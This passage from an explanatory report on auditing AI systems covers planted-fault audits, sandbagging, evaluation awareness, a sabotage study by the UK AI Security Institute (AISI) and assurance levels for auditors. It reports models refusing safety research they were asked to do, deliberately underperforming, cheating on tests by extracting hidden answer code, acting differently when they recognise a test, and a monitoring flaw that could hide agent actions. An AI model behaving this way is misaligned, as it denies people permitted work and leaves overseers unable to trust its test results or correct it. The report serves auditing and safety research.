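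| Audit | Measured hit rate | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Weight of evidence | Probability of a fault afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation, all models | 35.5% | 0.68 | 0.56 bits | 7.0% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 0.44 | 1.18 bits | 4.7% |
| Best tool, trained on documents, weaker concealment | 86.6% | 0.14 | 2.83 bits | 1.5% |
| Average tool, trained on conversations, stronger concealment | 22.2% | 0.82 | 0.29 bits | 8.3% |

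These conversions make the audits look more effective than they are. The agent had to guess at problems in every model, so it could never report that a model had none. In a real audit, someone would have to check up to ten guesses and reject the wrong ones, and the table assumes they never reject a correct one.

Repeating an audit also helps less when hit rates differ between faults. The agent investigated two behaviours 64 times each through ordinary conversation. It identified an excessive concern for animal welfare 60 times, but a habit of deferring to users who were wrong only 17 times. The average hit rate is 60%. If each of five audits had an independent 60% chance of finding the fault, a faulty model would pass all five 1% of the time. But if the two faults are equally likely, the chance is about 11%, nearly all of it from the fault that the agent usually misses.

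A second audit with a different method helps more than a repeat of the first. When the agent could read reports from Petri, an automated tool that tries preset scenarios, it found the deferring habit 41 times and the concern for animal welfare 37 times. Its average hit rate for the two was almost unchanged at 61%. If the two audits are independent for any given fault, a pair of audits by ordinary conversation would miss the fault about 27% of the time, while a pair with one audit of each kind would miss it about 15% of the time.

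### When the positive control fails

A planted fault may be too weak to provide a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 AuditBench models against preregistered criteria. Only seven passed by showing the planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and at a rate clearly more than 20 percentage points above an unmodified model's.

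Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all their main models showed the planted behaviour more often than an unmodified model, which is a much easier standard to meet. An auditor who finds nothing in a model that barely has the fault has not necessarily done a bad job, so weak controls can make an audit look worse than it is. Keeping only the strong controls can overstate how well an audit works. The researchers' own detection method worked on all seven models that passed, but that is weak evidence of how it would do on fainter faults.

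A positive control can also reveal that an audit isn't working at all. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) describes audits that test whether a model's output at one point in a text depends on what comes later, which it shouldn't. Three models looked clean only because their loaded copies were not working properly. The researchers discovered this when they planted faults in each copy to test the audit. Without that check, they write, they would have published three false clean results. They now accept a clean result only if the audit also finds the planted faults in the same loaded copy.

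### Measured false alarms

Estimating the false-alarm rate requires testing systems without the fault, and many audit studies include none. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) reports a test of a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model give an output chosen by an attacker. The detector raised an alarm on 12 of 48 models without backdoors, a false-alarm rate of 25%. If the AuditBench agent had the same rate, a clean result from ordinary conversation would provide 0.22 bits instead of 0.56.

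The US government's TrojAI programme also tested backdoor detectors on both poisoned and benign models, over several rounds. Its *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) concludes that detection is still difficult enough to need further research. Researchers can also check for hits and false alarms within a single model. To test an audit that looks for leaked exam questions, *CleanScore* (2026) describes training a model on 100 of the questions under audit and leaving out another 100 for comparison.

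False alarms can be a serious problem for skilled human auditors too. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team prepared five models, training two to hide their abilities during tests. It also gave the models distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team spent up to 160 person-hours looking for the two faulty models, but missed one and wrongly flagged all three benign models. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues caution that their exercise is too small to estimate rates from.

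Anthropic had more success with a lighter version of the audit it runs before releasing a model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on five models, three trained to sabotage the company's work and two benign. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts in total. A researcher then had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

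At 95% confidence, finding all three saboteurs shows only that the hit rate is at least 37%, and raising no false alarms on two benign models shows only that the false-alarm rate is at most 78%. A random choice of three of the five models would be right one time in ten. But the researcher also found explicit examples of sabotage by all three saboteurs, which is much stronger evidence than a lucky guess.

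The automated agent's summary and average scores revealed only one of the three faults. The agent had flagged individual transcripts that showed the other two, but these did not stand out in the averages because all five models misbehaved in various minor ways. A developer who published only the averages could therefore report a clean result even though the audit had found the fault.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

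All these hit rates are for faults that researchers planted. A fault that arises unintentionally in ordinary training might be easier or harder to find.

Planted faults are probably easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work showing that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. Some tools may also detect the training material instead of the fault. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. When the agent had that model write messages as the user, the messages included claims to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent a clue about where to look. A fault that didn't come from a set of example conversations might leave no such clue. Similarly, the best tool's advantage appears mainly on models trained on documents, whose training resembles the way the tool works.

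Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues note that directly training a model to underperform may hide the fault better than training that causes it by accident, partly because the model doesn't need to reason about it in text that an auditor could read. They also think that efforts to bring out hidden abilities may work better on their models than on natural cases, so tests with planted faults can understate or overstate an audit's ability to find natural ones, depending on the detection method.

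One response is to plant the same fault in several ways, as AuditBench (Sheshadri et al.) does because nobody knows which method best represents the faults of future models. Varying the method cannot establish that any of them is representative, but it does show how much the hit rate depends on the method. In AuditBench, changing only the method moves the average hit rate between 22.2% and 51.3%. Auditors who want to rule out a concealed fault should use the lower figure unless they have a specific reason to think it resembles the faults that are easier to find.

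Treutlein and colleagues tried to make the conditions more realistic by training their saboteurs on records of real work at Anthropic. The audit still found the sabotage, but the models were easier to catch because they also sabotaged some coding tasks unrelated to the company. None of the models had learned to hide its sabotage from auditors, and Treutlein and colleagues claim only that the audit can catch overt saboteurs.

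An audit that finds a natural fault provides more direct evidence. Anthropic's agents independently found unusual behaviours in Claude 4 that the company described in its system card. But nobody knows how many natural faults the same agents missed, so these successes don't give a hit rate. A developer can learn more by checking whether the audit would have caught a fault that surfaced after release, as Williams and colleagues did for calculator hacking.

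METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, assessed natural faults in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour. Both OpenAI and METR had noticed such conduct, and METR took this as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. That inference is reasonable for tendencies that appear as openly as the cheating did, but much weaker for concealed ones, because catching many obvious faults doesn't show what share of the hidden ones an audit would catch. METR says it could become more worried if later models show far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection.

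### Tests give a lower bound on capability

An auditor either finds a planted fault or doesn't. Claims about capability need separate treatment because a test score measures only what a system achieved with the help it received, so it is a lower bound on what the system can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between that score and the score the system would get with better elicitation.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how this lower bound behaves. They place dangerous capabilities on a single scale and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate of how dangerous a system is. Each part of the scale has a test sensitivity r, the rate at which tests detect capabilities at that level. If a system's true level is y and the threshold for concern is y*, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is

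chance of missing = exp(−total sensitivity between y* and y)

Only tests set from the threshold up to the system's true level can show that the system has crossed the threshold. Passing an easier test shows only a lesser capability, and the system can't pass a harder one.

Suppose the threshold is 5, the system has reached 10, and the sensitivity is 0.5 per unit throughout. The total sensitivity is 5 × 0.5, or 2.5, so the chance that the tests miss the crossing is exp(−2.5), about 8%. They would miss it 78% of the time if the system had only reached 5.5, so the tests are worst at catching systems that have just crossed the threshold. Once the system is well above the threshold, the estimate falls about two units short of the true level on average.

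Gaps in testing above the threshold make the tests more likely to miss the crossing. If the evaluators have few tests for the most severe dangers, so that the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, the total falls to 0.9 and the chance of missing the crossing rises to about 41%. Bova and colleagues find that the tests can miss the crossing more than 80% of the time if the threshold itself lies in the weakly tested part of the scale.

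These numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that test sensitivity is usually difficult to measure, and their model assumes that tests never raise false alarms and that dangers fit on one scale. The model still helps explain why passing many easy safety tests, or failing many extremely hard capability tests, may provide little evidence about a threshold between them.

### How far better elicitation raises scores

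The auditing experiments also tested the auditing agents, giving recent measurements of how much elicitation can matter. With a plain version of the best AuditBench tool, Claude Haiku 4.5 did no better than with ordinary conversation. Adding software that wrote varied inputs for it raised its success rate to 58.0%. The model and its access to the target were the same, so a test with the plain tool would have understated its auditing ability by more than 20 percentage points. In two thirds of the investigations that offered the plain tool, the agent never used it. Anthropic's agents gained even more from pooling, which roughly tripled their success rate.

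Training can also bring out ability that prompts do not. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of the models that were hiding their abilities. They could confirm this because they had given each of those models a password that unlocked its real ability. The same training sometimes also raised the scores of benign models, so the original test had understated what those models could do. Training on examples from other tasks, where the models weren't hiding anything, did not restore performance.

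An upper bound on a system's capability needs an argument about what further effort would have revealed. An evaluator might show that scores stopped rising as testers added tools and attempts, that the testers put in more effort than people who might misuse the system could, or that the same methods recovered a known ability in a positive control. Each of these results limits what further effort could plausibly achieve, but none rules out that a new technique would achieve more.

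The evaluator could also leave a margin for future improvements, but past gains vary too much to show how large it should be. Suppose a system succeeds at a dangerous task 20% of the time and the threshold for concern is 50%. The best AuditBench tool multiplied the success rate in its experiment by about 1.6, and pooling Anthropic's agents multiplied it by about 3.2. A gain like the first would raise the system's rate to about 33%, while one like the second would raise it to about 65%, above the threshold. Neither experiment measured a dangerous capability, so the evaluator would need evidence about the task itself to tell which gain is the better guide.

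### When a system reaches the test's ceiling

Upper bounds are even harder to establish when a test has few difficult tasks. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system completes half the time. A task's length is how long a skilled person would need to complete it. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. A system that failed all five could still have a success rate of up to 45% on tasks of that length, at 95% confidence.

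METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The cheating made the model's time horizon harder to estimate, because the result depended on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
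|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. A cheating attempt doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, but counting it as a failure assumes it couldn't, and counting it as a success assumes it could. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions but left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. For someone trying to rule out a dangerous capability, METR's usual method is the least cautious of the three because it gives the lowest estimate.

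METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. This reasoning could give a correct upper bound on the model's capabilities even though the time-horizon test failed to provide one. But it depends on OpenAI's scores being accurate and on the model not having departed sharply from the trend.

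## Systems that behave differently when tested

An auditor who measures a hit rate on planted faults assumes that the next faulty system will show its fault just as readily. That assumption fails if the system can tell a test from real use and behaves better in the test. Kaur points out that the hit rate measured on a positive control is then too high for the system under audit, so a clean result is weaker evidence than her formula implies.

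Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to tell when someone is testing it. A model may recognise that a request looks artificial and still answer as it otherwise would, in which case the test is a fair sample of its behaviour. It may also act on that recognition, for example by deliberately doing badly on a task it could do, often called sandbagging, so that the test understates its abilities. Taylor and colleagues note that developers can also cause hidden underperformance by mistake, for example when training meant to remove a dangerous ability only conceals it.

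A model can behave differently when tested without having a motive. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, distinguishes a model that has overfitted to features that tests share from one that behaves differently to satisfy different objectives. An auditor who sees only test results can't tell the two apart. To show that ordinary training can produce this behaviour, he fine-tuned a small Llama model, which then complied perfectly when a prompt openly signalled a test but behaved differently when the prompt only implied one.

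### How recognition limits a clean result

In Kaur's example of an audit with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.11, or 3.17 bits of evidence. Suppose that half of all unsafe systems recognise the audit and behave well enough that it never flags them. The audit still finds 90% of the others, so its overall hit rate falls to 0.45. The ratio rises to 0.55/0.9, or 0.61, which is 0.71 bits. An auditor who began with a 50% probability that the system was unsafe would end at 38% instead of 10%.

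More audits don't solve the problem if the same systems recognise all of them. Suppose there are no false alarms, a share s of unsafe systems recognises every audit and passes, and each audit has a hit rate of q on the rest. The likelihood ratio of n clean audits is then

s + (1 − s) × (1 − q)^n

Further audits shrink the second term towards zero but leave the first unchanged, so the ratio never falls below s. If half of unsafe systems recognise the audits, the evidence for safety can't exceed one bit. The table shows the weight of evidence, in bits, when each audit finds 90% of the unsafe systems that don't recognise it.

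| Share of unsafe systems that recognise every audit | One clean audit | Two | Five | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.32 | 6.64 | 16.61 | None |
| 10% | 2.40 | 3.20 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

False alarms don't raise these limits. An unsafe system that behaves exactly like an acceptable one in every audit is just as likely to pass, so the ratio still can't fall below s.

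These limits apply only if the same systems recognise every audit. If each unsafe system instead had an independent 50% chance of recognising each audit, five clean audits would have a ratio of 0.05, or 4.3 bits. Auditors therefore learn more by varying whatever makes the tests recognisable than by repeating the same tests.

Kaur gives the general form of the argument. If a system makes one decision about how to behave under test, and its safety affects the results only through that decision, then all the results together contain no more information about its safety than the decision does. In the example, every acceptable system and half of the unsafe ones decide to behave well. Learning that a system had decided this would halve the odds that it is unsafe, and even a thousand clean results can't lower them further. The limit is one bit because half of the unsafe systems behave well, not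 because the decision has two options. It applies only to clean results, since a single confirmed failure would still expose an unsafe system.

A system might also recognise some tests and miss others. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, considers a system with harm rate p that recognises each test with probability d, and whose chance of failing falls by a proportion e when it does. Its failure rate in testing is

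p × (1 − d × e)

A system with a 1% harm rate has about a 5% chance of passing all 299 tests in an audit. If it recognises 80% of the tests as tests and never fails those, the chance rises to about 55%. An auditor who knew this could correct for it by dividing the upper confidence bound by 0.2, the share of tests the system doesn't recognise. But if the system recognises every test and never fails one, that share is zero, and no number of tests can put a bound on its harm rate.

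### A ceiling on the gap between test and use

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, calculates how far a system's behaviour in tests can differ from its behaviour in use. The answer depends on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it measures how much the system's observations reveal about whether it is in a test. If test and use are equally likely beforehand, then

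difference in average harm ≤ B × √(2 × I)

where B is the greatest harm that the scoring rule allows for one use, and I is the mutual information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

If the probability of every set of actions the system might take differs by at most t between test and use, average harm differs by at most B × t. A standard inequality shows that t is at most the square root of twice the information that the actions carry about the setting. The actions can't carry more of this information than the observations that led to them, which proves the formula.

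Suppose a system has only one cue to whether it is being tested, and that cue lets it guess correctly 55% of the time. The cue carries about 0.005 nats, so if harm is scored from 0 to 1, average harm in testing and in deployment can differ by at most 0.1. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.01 would require a cue that let the system guess correctly no more than 50.5% of the time. Cues also accumulate over a long task. A hundred independent cues that each allow 55% accuracy could carry 0.5 nats, which raises the limit to 1, the largest difference possible, so the limit no longer rules anything out.

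The bound is a worst case, since a system with plenty of information about its setting may never use it. The observations include the tasks themselves, so I also rises when the tests cover different subjects from real use, as with the rare triggers that Srivastava analyses. The same action must also receive the same harm score in both settings. Without that condition, average harm could differ even if the system had no cue at all. (The paper's appendix first derives a ceiling twice as high, but the lower one is correct when the scoring is the same.)

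The formula is hard to apply because I is generally impossible to calculate for long interactions, as Santos-Grueiro acknowledges. A guarantee about the gap requires an upper bound on the information available, but asking a model to pick out tests gives only a lower bound, because better elicitation might reveal more.

### From recognising a test to acting on it

Models can come to recognize tests more often as training proceeds. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. A hit rate measured on an early version of a model may therefore be too high for the finished one.

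One outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model had mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 Anthropic document on the case.

Researchers have to change recognition and measure behaviour to find out whether one affects the other. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to show a marker when it recognises a test without saying so. Telling the model that a scenario was an evaluation made the marker more frequent, and telling it that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can also be evaluated. This is clear evidence that recognition can control behaviour, but the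 researchers had trained the model to work that way.

A model's behavior can also depend on the purpose it attributes to a test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) studied the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on a set of safety prompts. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of safety. When they inserted statements describing these kinds of tests into runs where the model had not mentioned a test, 10 of the 11 statements moved compliance in the predicted direction.

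A model that recognizes it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. If it mistakes a safety test for a test of skill, it may comply with requests it would refuse in use, which raises the false-alarm rate. If it recognizes that the test is about safety, it may refuse requests it would accept in use, which lowers the hit rate. An evaluator who reports only that total recognition fell by half hasn't shown that the second problem shrank.

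Sycophancy, as well as scheming, could explain why a model behaves differently when tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment on GPT-OSS-20b in which strengthening internal activity associated with sycophancy increased the model's recognition of tests about as much as strengthening activity associated with scheming did. A model that tries to please its testers could hide a fault or display one they seem to expect.

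### The AISI search for research sabotage

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has looked for misbehaviour that a system might have reason to hide. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models working as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. The models were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Another copy of Sonnet 4.5 simulated the users and the output of the software tools.

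The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the task, whether the model worked alone, and whether the research would alter the model being tested. An automated grader flagged a small share of runs as sabotage. People reviewed a sample of the flagged runs and judged every run in the sample to be a false alarm, mostly because the model had given reasonable grounds for not doing the best possible job.

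Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused to help with research. Whether they refused depended mainly on the purpose of the research. They refused much more often when it aimed to reduce a model's self-preservation, for example, than when it aimed to improve mathematics. Sonnet 4.5 also twice refused to help with AISI's real research, so this behaviour isn't confined to simulations.

A model that openly refuses a task has had no chance to sabotage it covertly, so refusals reduce the number of useful trials. If 200 of 500 runs end in refusal and the other 300 show no sabotage, the upper bound on the sabotage rate among tasks the model accepts is 1%, not the 0.6% obtained by counting all 500 runs.

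Souly and colleagues also measured how easily the models could recognise the simulation. They had built it to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and compared it with records of AISI staff using the real product. When the simulation covered the same kinds of task as those records, the best of the three Claude models picked out the simulated session 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models recognised the sabotage scenarios much more easily, often citing how unusually sensitive and high-stakes the situations were.

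The Opus 4.5 preview mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. These rates don't measure how often recognising a test changed behaviour, since models often raised the possibility and then carried on as if the work were real. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but AISI couldn't read its reasoning.

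How much the clean result rules out depends on which measure of recognition is more accurate. If the Opus 4.5 preview recognised only the 17.1% of cases in which it mentioned a test, and would never commit sabotage in those, the upper bound on its sabotage rate would rise by only about a fifth. If it recognised every scenario and would commit sabotage only when confident that nobody was watching, the runs would provide no upper bound. The model could recognise the scenarios when asked, which makes the second case possible but doesn't show that it is likely.

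The study is therefore good evidence that models do not often commit sabotage in these scenarios when they treat them as real. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model could save sabotage for safer opportunities, and the study is weak evidence against this. They also did not test other routes to harm, such as poisoning training data.

### Looking for hidden abilities

A low score on a test for dangerous capabilities is reassuring, so a system can appear safe by deliberately underperforming. AISI studied this problem with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI in the exercise by Taylor and colleagues. The only model that the investigators cleared in the first phase was one of the two underperforming ones.

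Reading transcripts and varying the prompts worked poorly because the underperforming models answered much like genuinely weaker models. The investigators also used probes, simple classifiers that detect patterns in a model's internal activity. The probes correctly indicated deception in one underperforming model, but the benign models' odd habits also triggered them. The investigators had done better in an easier practice round, though they still missed one underperforming model.

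Training on a correct answer was more useful. It restored the hidden abilities, and an auditor can train every model this way and retest it without knowing which ones are hiding something. But success on both of the underperforming models tested shows only, at 95% confidence, that the method works at least 22% of the time. Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities locked behind a password may be easier to restore than those a model hides to serve its own goal. The auditor also needs a correct answer to the task, which may be hard to obtain if the task is dangerous.

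### How much evidence the remedies restore

More realistic tests help by reducing the share of unsafe systems that recognise them. If that share falls from 50% to 10%, the maximum evidence that clean audits can provide rises from 1 bit to 3.3 bits. AISI made its simulation more realistic, and Sonnet 4.5 judged it less test-like than the original version of the testing software 74% of the time. This result doesn't measure the share of unsafe systems that would still recognise the tests and behave well, which sets the limit on the evidence.

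An unusual task can also make a model suspicious, even when the software is realistic. Souly and colleagues argue that this suspicion is harmless if the same tasks occur equally often in real use, because the model would be just as suspicious there. That argument is reasonable for routine coding, but it is less useful for high-stakes opportunities that evaluators have to invent because models don't yet encounter them in real use.

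Internal measurements can detect that a model recognises an audit even when its output doesn't show it. Suppose that half of unsafe systems and half of acceptable ones recognise the audits, that acceptable systems never fail them, and that a probe detects recognition 80% of the time with no false positives. After many clean audits in which the probe detects no recognition, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable approaches 0.1/0.6, or 0.17, which is 2.6 bits of evidence that the system is acceptable. If the probe does detect recognition, the ratio is 1, because unsafe and acceptable systems are equally likely to produce that result. The clean audits then provide no evidence, and the auditor needs a different test.

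Developers can also try to retrain a model so that it no longer recognises tests. Santos-Grueiro tried this on two small open models by training them to make cues about the setting harder to read from their internal activity. In one case, a probe could no longer read the cue, but the misbehaviour continued until he made the training much stronger. In others, the misbehaviour stopped while the cue was still readable, or came back under stronger training. These minimal experiments measured each misbehaviour with one fixed prompt, but they show why a probe that finds nothing does not prove that behaviour no longer depends on the cue. Retraining also changes the system, so the result applies to the product only if the developer releases the retrained version.

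Observing real use can eliminate the distortion. In the scheme that deVadoss proposes, an auditor secretly chooses a random sample of uses before they happen and records the choice in a form that nobody can read or alter. An independent judge later scores those uses, and the auditor reveals the list. The system cannot detect which uses are in the sample, so its harm rate there is on average its harm rate in use. If 300 sampled uses show no harm, we can rule out a harm rate of 1% or higher with 95% confidence, even if the system would recognise every conventional test.

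His numerical checks use only synthetic data, and the guarantee holds only if someone can recognise the harm afterwards and the system can't detect the scoring while it acts. The sample must also be large enough to catch rare failures, and it can't include opportunities that haven't yet arisen. This evidence is available only after people have started using the system, so a developer who relies on it has to begin with uses in which a failure would do little damage. Those may be the uses in which an unsafe system has least reason to misbehave.

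## What an auditor's access allows the auditor to conclude

Most ways of dealing with systems that recognise tests require access that only the developer can give. An auditor needs a model's internal activity to attach a probe, its weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine its behaviour) to retrain it, and the company's records to sample real uses. An auditor who lacks any of these can't test some of the explanations for a clean result.

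### An audit step by step

The auditor first specifies the claim to be tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an assessment of whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, including during internal use by OpenAI's own staff. A testable claim would name the models, the dates and the kinds of use. If it covers only one model over three months, the question remains open for every other model and every earlier month, however thorough the audit is.

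What an auditor can conclude also depends on who writes the criteria. If an agent switches off a logging tool because the tool slows it down, that may be attempted subversion under one rule and an ordinary mistake under another. If the company writes the rule, the auditor can confirm that the company meets its own standard but not that it would meet a stricter one. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors to work to, including time for fixing problems before publication. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to define the metrics and criteria themselves.

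Suppose the auditor then requests evidence, and the company hands over records of a million agent sessions. Checking that these records are accurate doesn't show that they are complete, because a missing session leaves no trace in the others. The auditor also needs an independent count of the sessions, for example from the logs of the servers the agents ran on.

An auditor who has the records can test a sample. If 300 sessions drawn at random contain no attempt at subversion, the upper bound on the share of sessions with an attempt is about 1%, which still allows 10,000 attempts in the million sessions. If 5% of all sessions might be missing from the records, the bound rises to about 6%, because every missing session could contain an attempt. A sample that the company selects provides no bound unless the auditor has grounds to trust the selection. An auditor who reads only the sessions that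 the company's monitor flagged cannot rule out attempts that the monitor missed.

A random sample of 300 sessions is therefore a poor test of the claim that there were no attempts. An automated search of all one million sessions could be a better test if the auditor planted some fake attempts beforehand and measured how many the search found.

Finally, the auditor issues a conclusion and states which models and dates it covers, what the auditor saw, and which requests the company refused. Financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence issue a disclaimer of opinion, a statement that they are unable to reach a conclusion. AI auditors need the same option because readers will draw very different conclusions from "we found no subversion" and "we could not tell whether there was subversion," even though both may be true of the same files.

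### Outputs, internals and company records

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues against relying on outputs alone. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs. White-box access adds the weights and internal activity, so the auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, instead of guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. The paper uses "outside-the-box" access to mean access to information about how the developer built and tested the system, such as its code, training data and internal test results.

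The exercise by Marks and colleagues is consistent with the argument that access matters. The one team that missed the planted objective had only black-box access, while the other three had the weights and the training data. However, if access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be that team. Taylor and colleagues provide stronger evidence that access to the weights matters for testing whether a model has hidden abilities, since retraining revealed abilities that prompting had missed.

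More access doesn't always raise the hit rate. In AuditBench, the best tool used only text, and a tool that adjusted the model's internals did worse than ordinary conversation. An auditor with deeper access can still use every black-box method, so the extra access does harm only if it takes time away from better methods.

An auditor cannot settle claims about the company from a model's outputs or weights alone. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to examine the system that monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Testing the model alone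 could not have ruled out this vulnerability, because the fault was in the software around the model.

Training records let an auditor test a different set of hypotheses. Outside evaluators have usually tested the final checkpoint, the saved copy of the model that the company is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Earlier checkpoints also let an auditor check whether evaluation awareness, the model's ability to recognise tests, increased during training. An auditor with only the finished model can measure how often it recognises tests but can't tell whether training raised that rate.

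Staff can point out things an auditor didn't know to request. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says employees help auditors find their blind spots, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| Access | What it lets the auditor exclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Frequent failures on inputs like those tested | Untried triggers, hidden abilities, behaviour before release |
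| Weights and internal activity | Hidden abilities that a proven retraining method would restore | What training rewarded, how the company uses and monitors the model |
| Training records, logs and staff | Frequent misbehaviour in recorded internal use, known gaps in monitoring | Anything missing from the records or that staff don't mention |

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An assurance level is a grade for how much the auditors checked themselves and how much they took on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They recommend that developers of highly capable systems start at AAL-1 and that the leading few aim to reach AAL-2 soon.

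| Level | What auditors check | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, the peak of current practice | Mainly the properties of a particular system | That much of the information from the company is accurate |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less about the company's statements, though they still rely on some |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Less again, but they can't exclude material deception |
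| AAL-4 | The same range, with enough verification to exclude material deception | That the verification methods work |

Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. They call for research to make such audits possible and affordable, then trials at the leading companies. One difficulty is that auditors would need to see information that companies have good reasons to protect, such as model weights and security arrangements. One proposed solution is for an AI system to analyse or summarise material too sensitive to share, but the auditor would then have to trust that system. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack already had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human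 researchers.

At AAL-4, auditors could rule out "materially significant deception", meaning deception serious enough to change the audit's conclusion. A company could deceive its auditors by giving them a safer copy of the model than the one it uses, or by leaving a training run out of its records. The auditor could rule out a substituted model by comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested weights with one taken from the servers in use. The auditor could rule out a hidden training run by comparing the total computing power that the company's hardware consumed with the amount used by the disclosed runs. Any gap would need an explanation. Both checks require measurements that the company cannot falsify.

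A company can also study its auditors' methods and may learn to defeat their checks. The larger the share of deceptive companies that could defeat every check, the weaker the evidence that clean audits can provide. The share of unsafe systems that recognise every test limits this evidence in the same way.

The levels are ranked, with AAL-2 above AAL-1, but the difference between them isn't expressed as a probability. An AAL-2 audit with a poor search method could provide less evidence about a particular fault than an AAL-1 audit with a good one. Assigning numbers to the levels would require trials in which teams with different access searched for the same planted faults. Those would need to include false records and substituted models as well as faults in the model itself.

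### The audit risk model

Financial auditors decide how much checking they need with a formula that does use probabilities:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the probability that a material error arises in the accounts. Control risk is the probability that the company's own checks fail to stop it, and detection risk is the probability that the auditor then misses it. The product of the three is audit risk, the probability that the accounts contain a material error and the auditor approves them.

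Suppose an auditor of an AI system wants an audit risk of at most 5% and estimates the inherent risk of a serious fault at 0.8 and the control risk at 0.5. The detection risk can then be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%, so the audit needs a hit rate of at least 87.5%. If the auditor cannot examine the company's controls, the cautious choice is to set control risk at 1, which raises the required hit rate to about 94%. Access to the controls therefore reduces how much the auditor must establish by testing the system.

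The best AuditBench tool had a hit rate of 58%. With the original estimates for the other two factors, that would give an audit risk of about 17%, more than three times the target.

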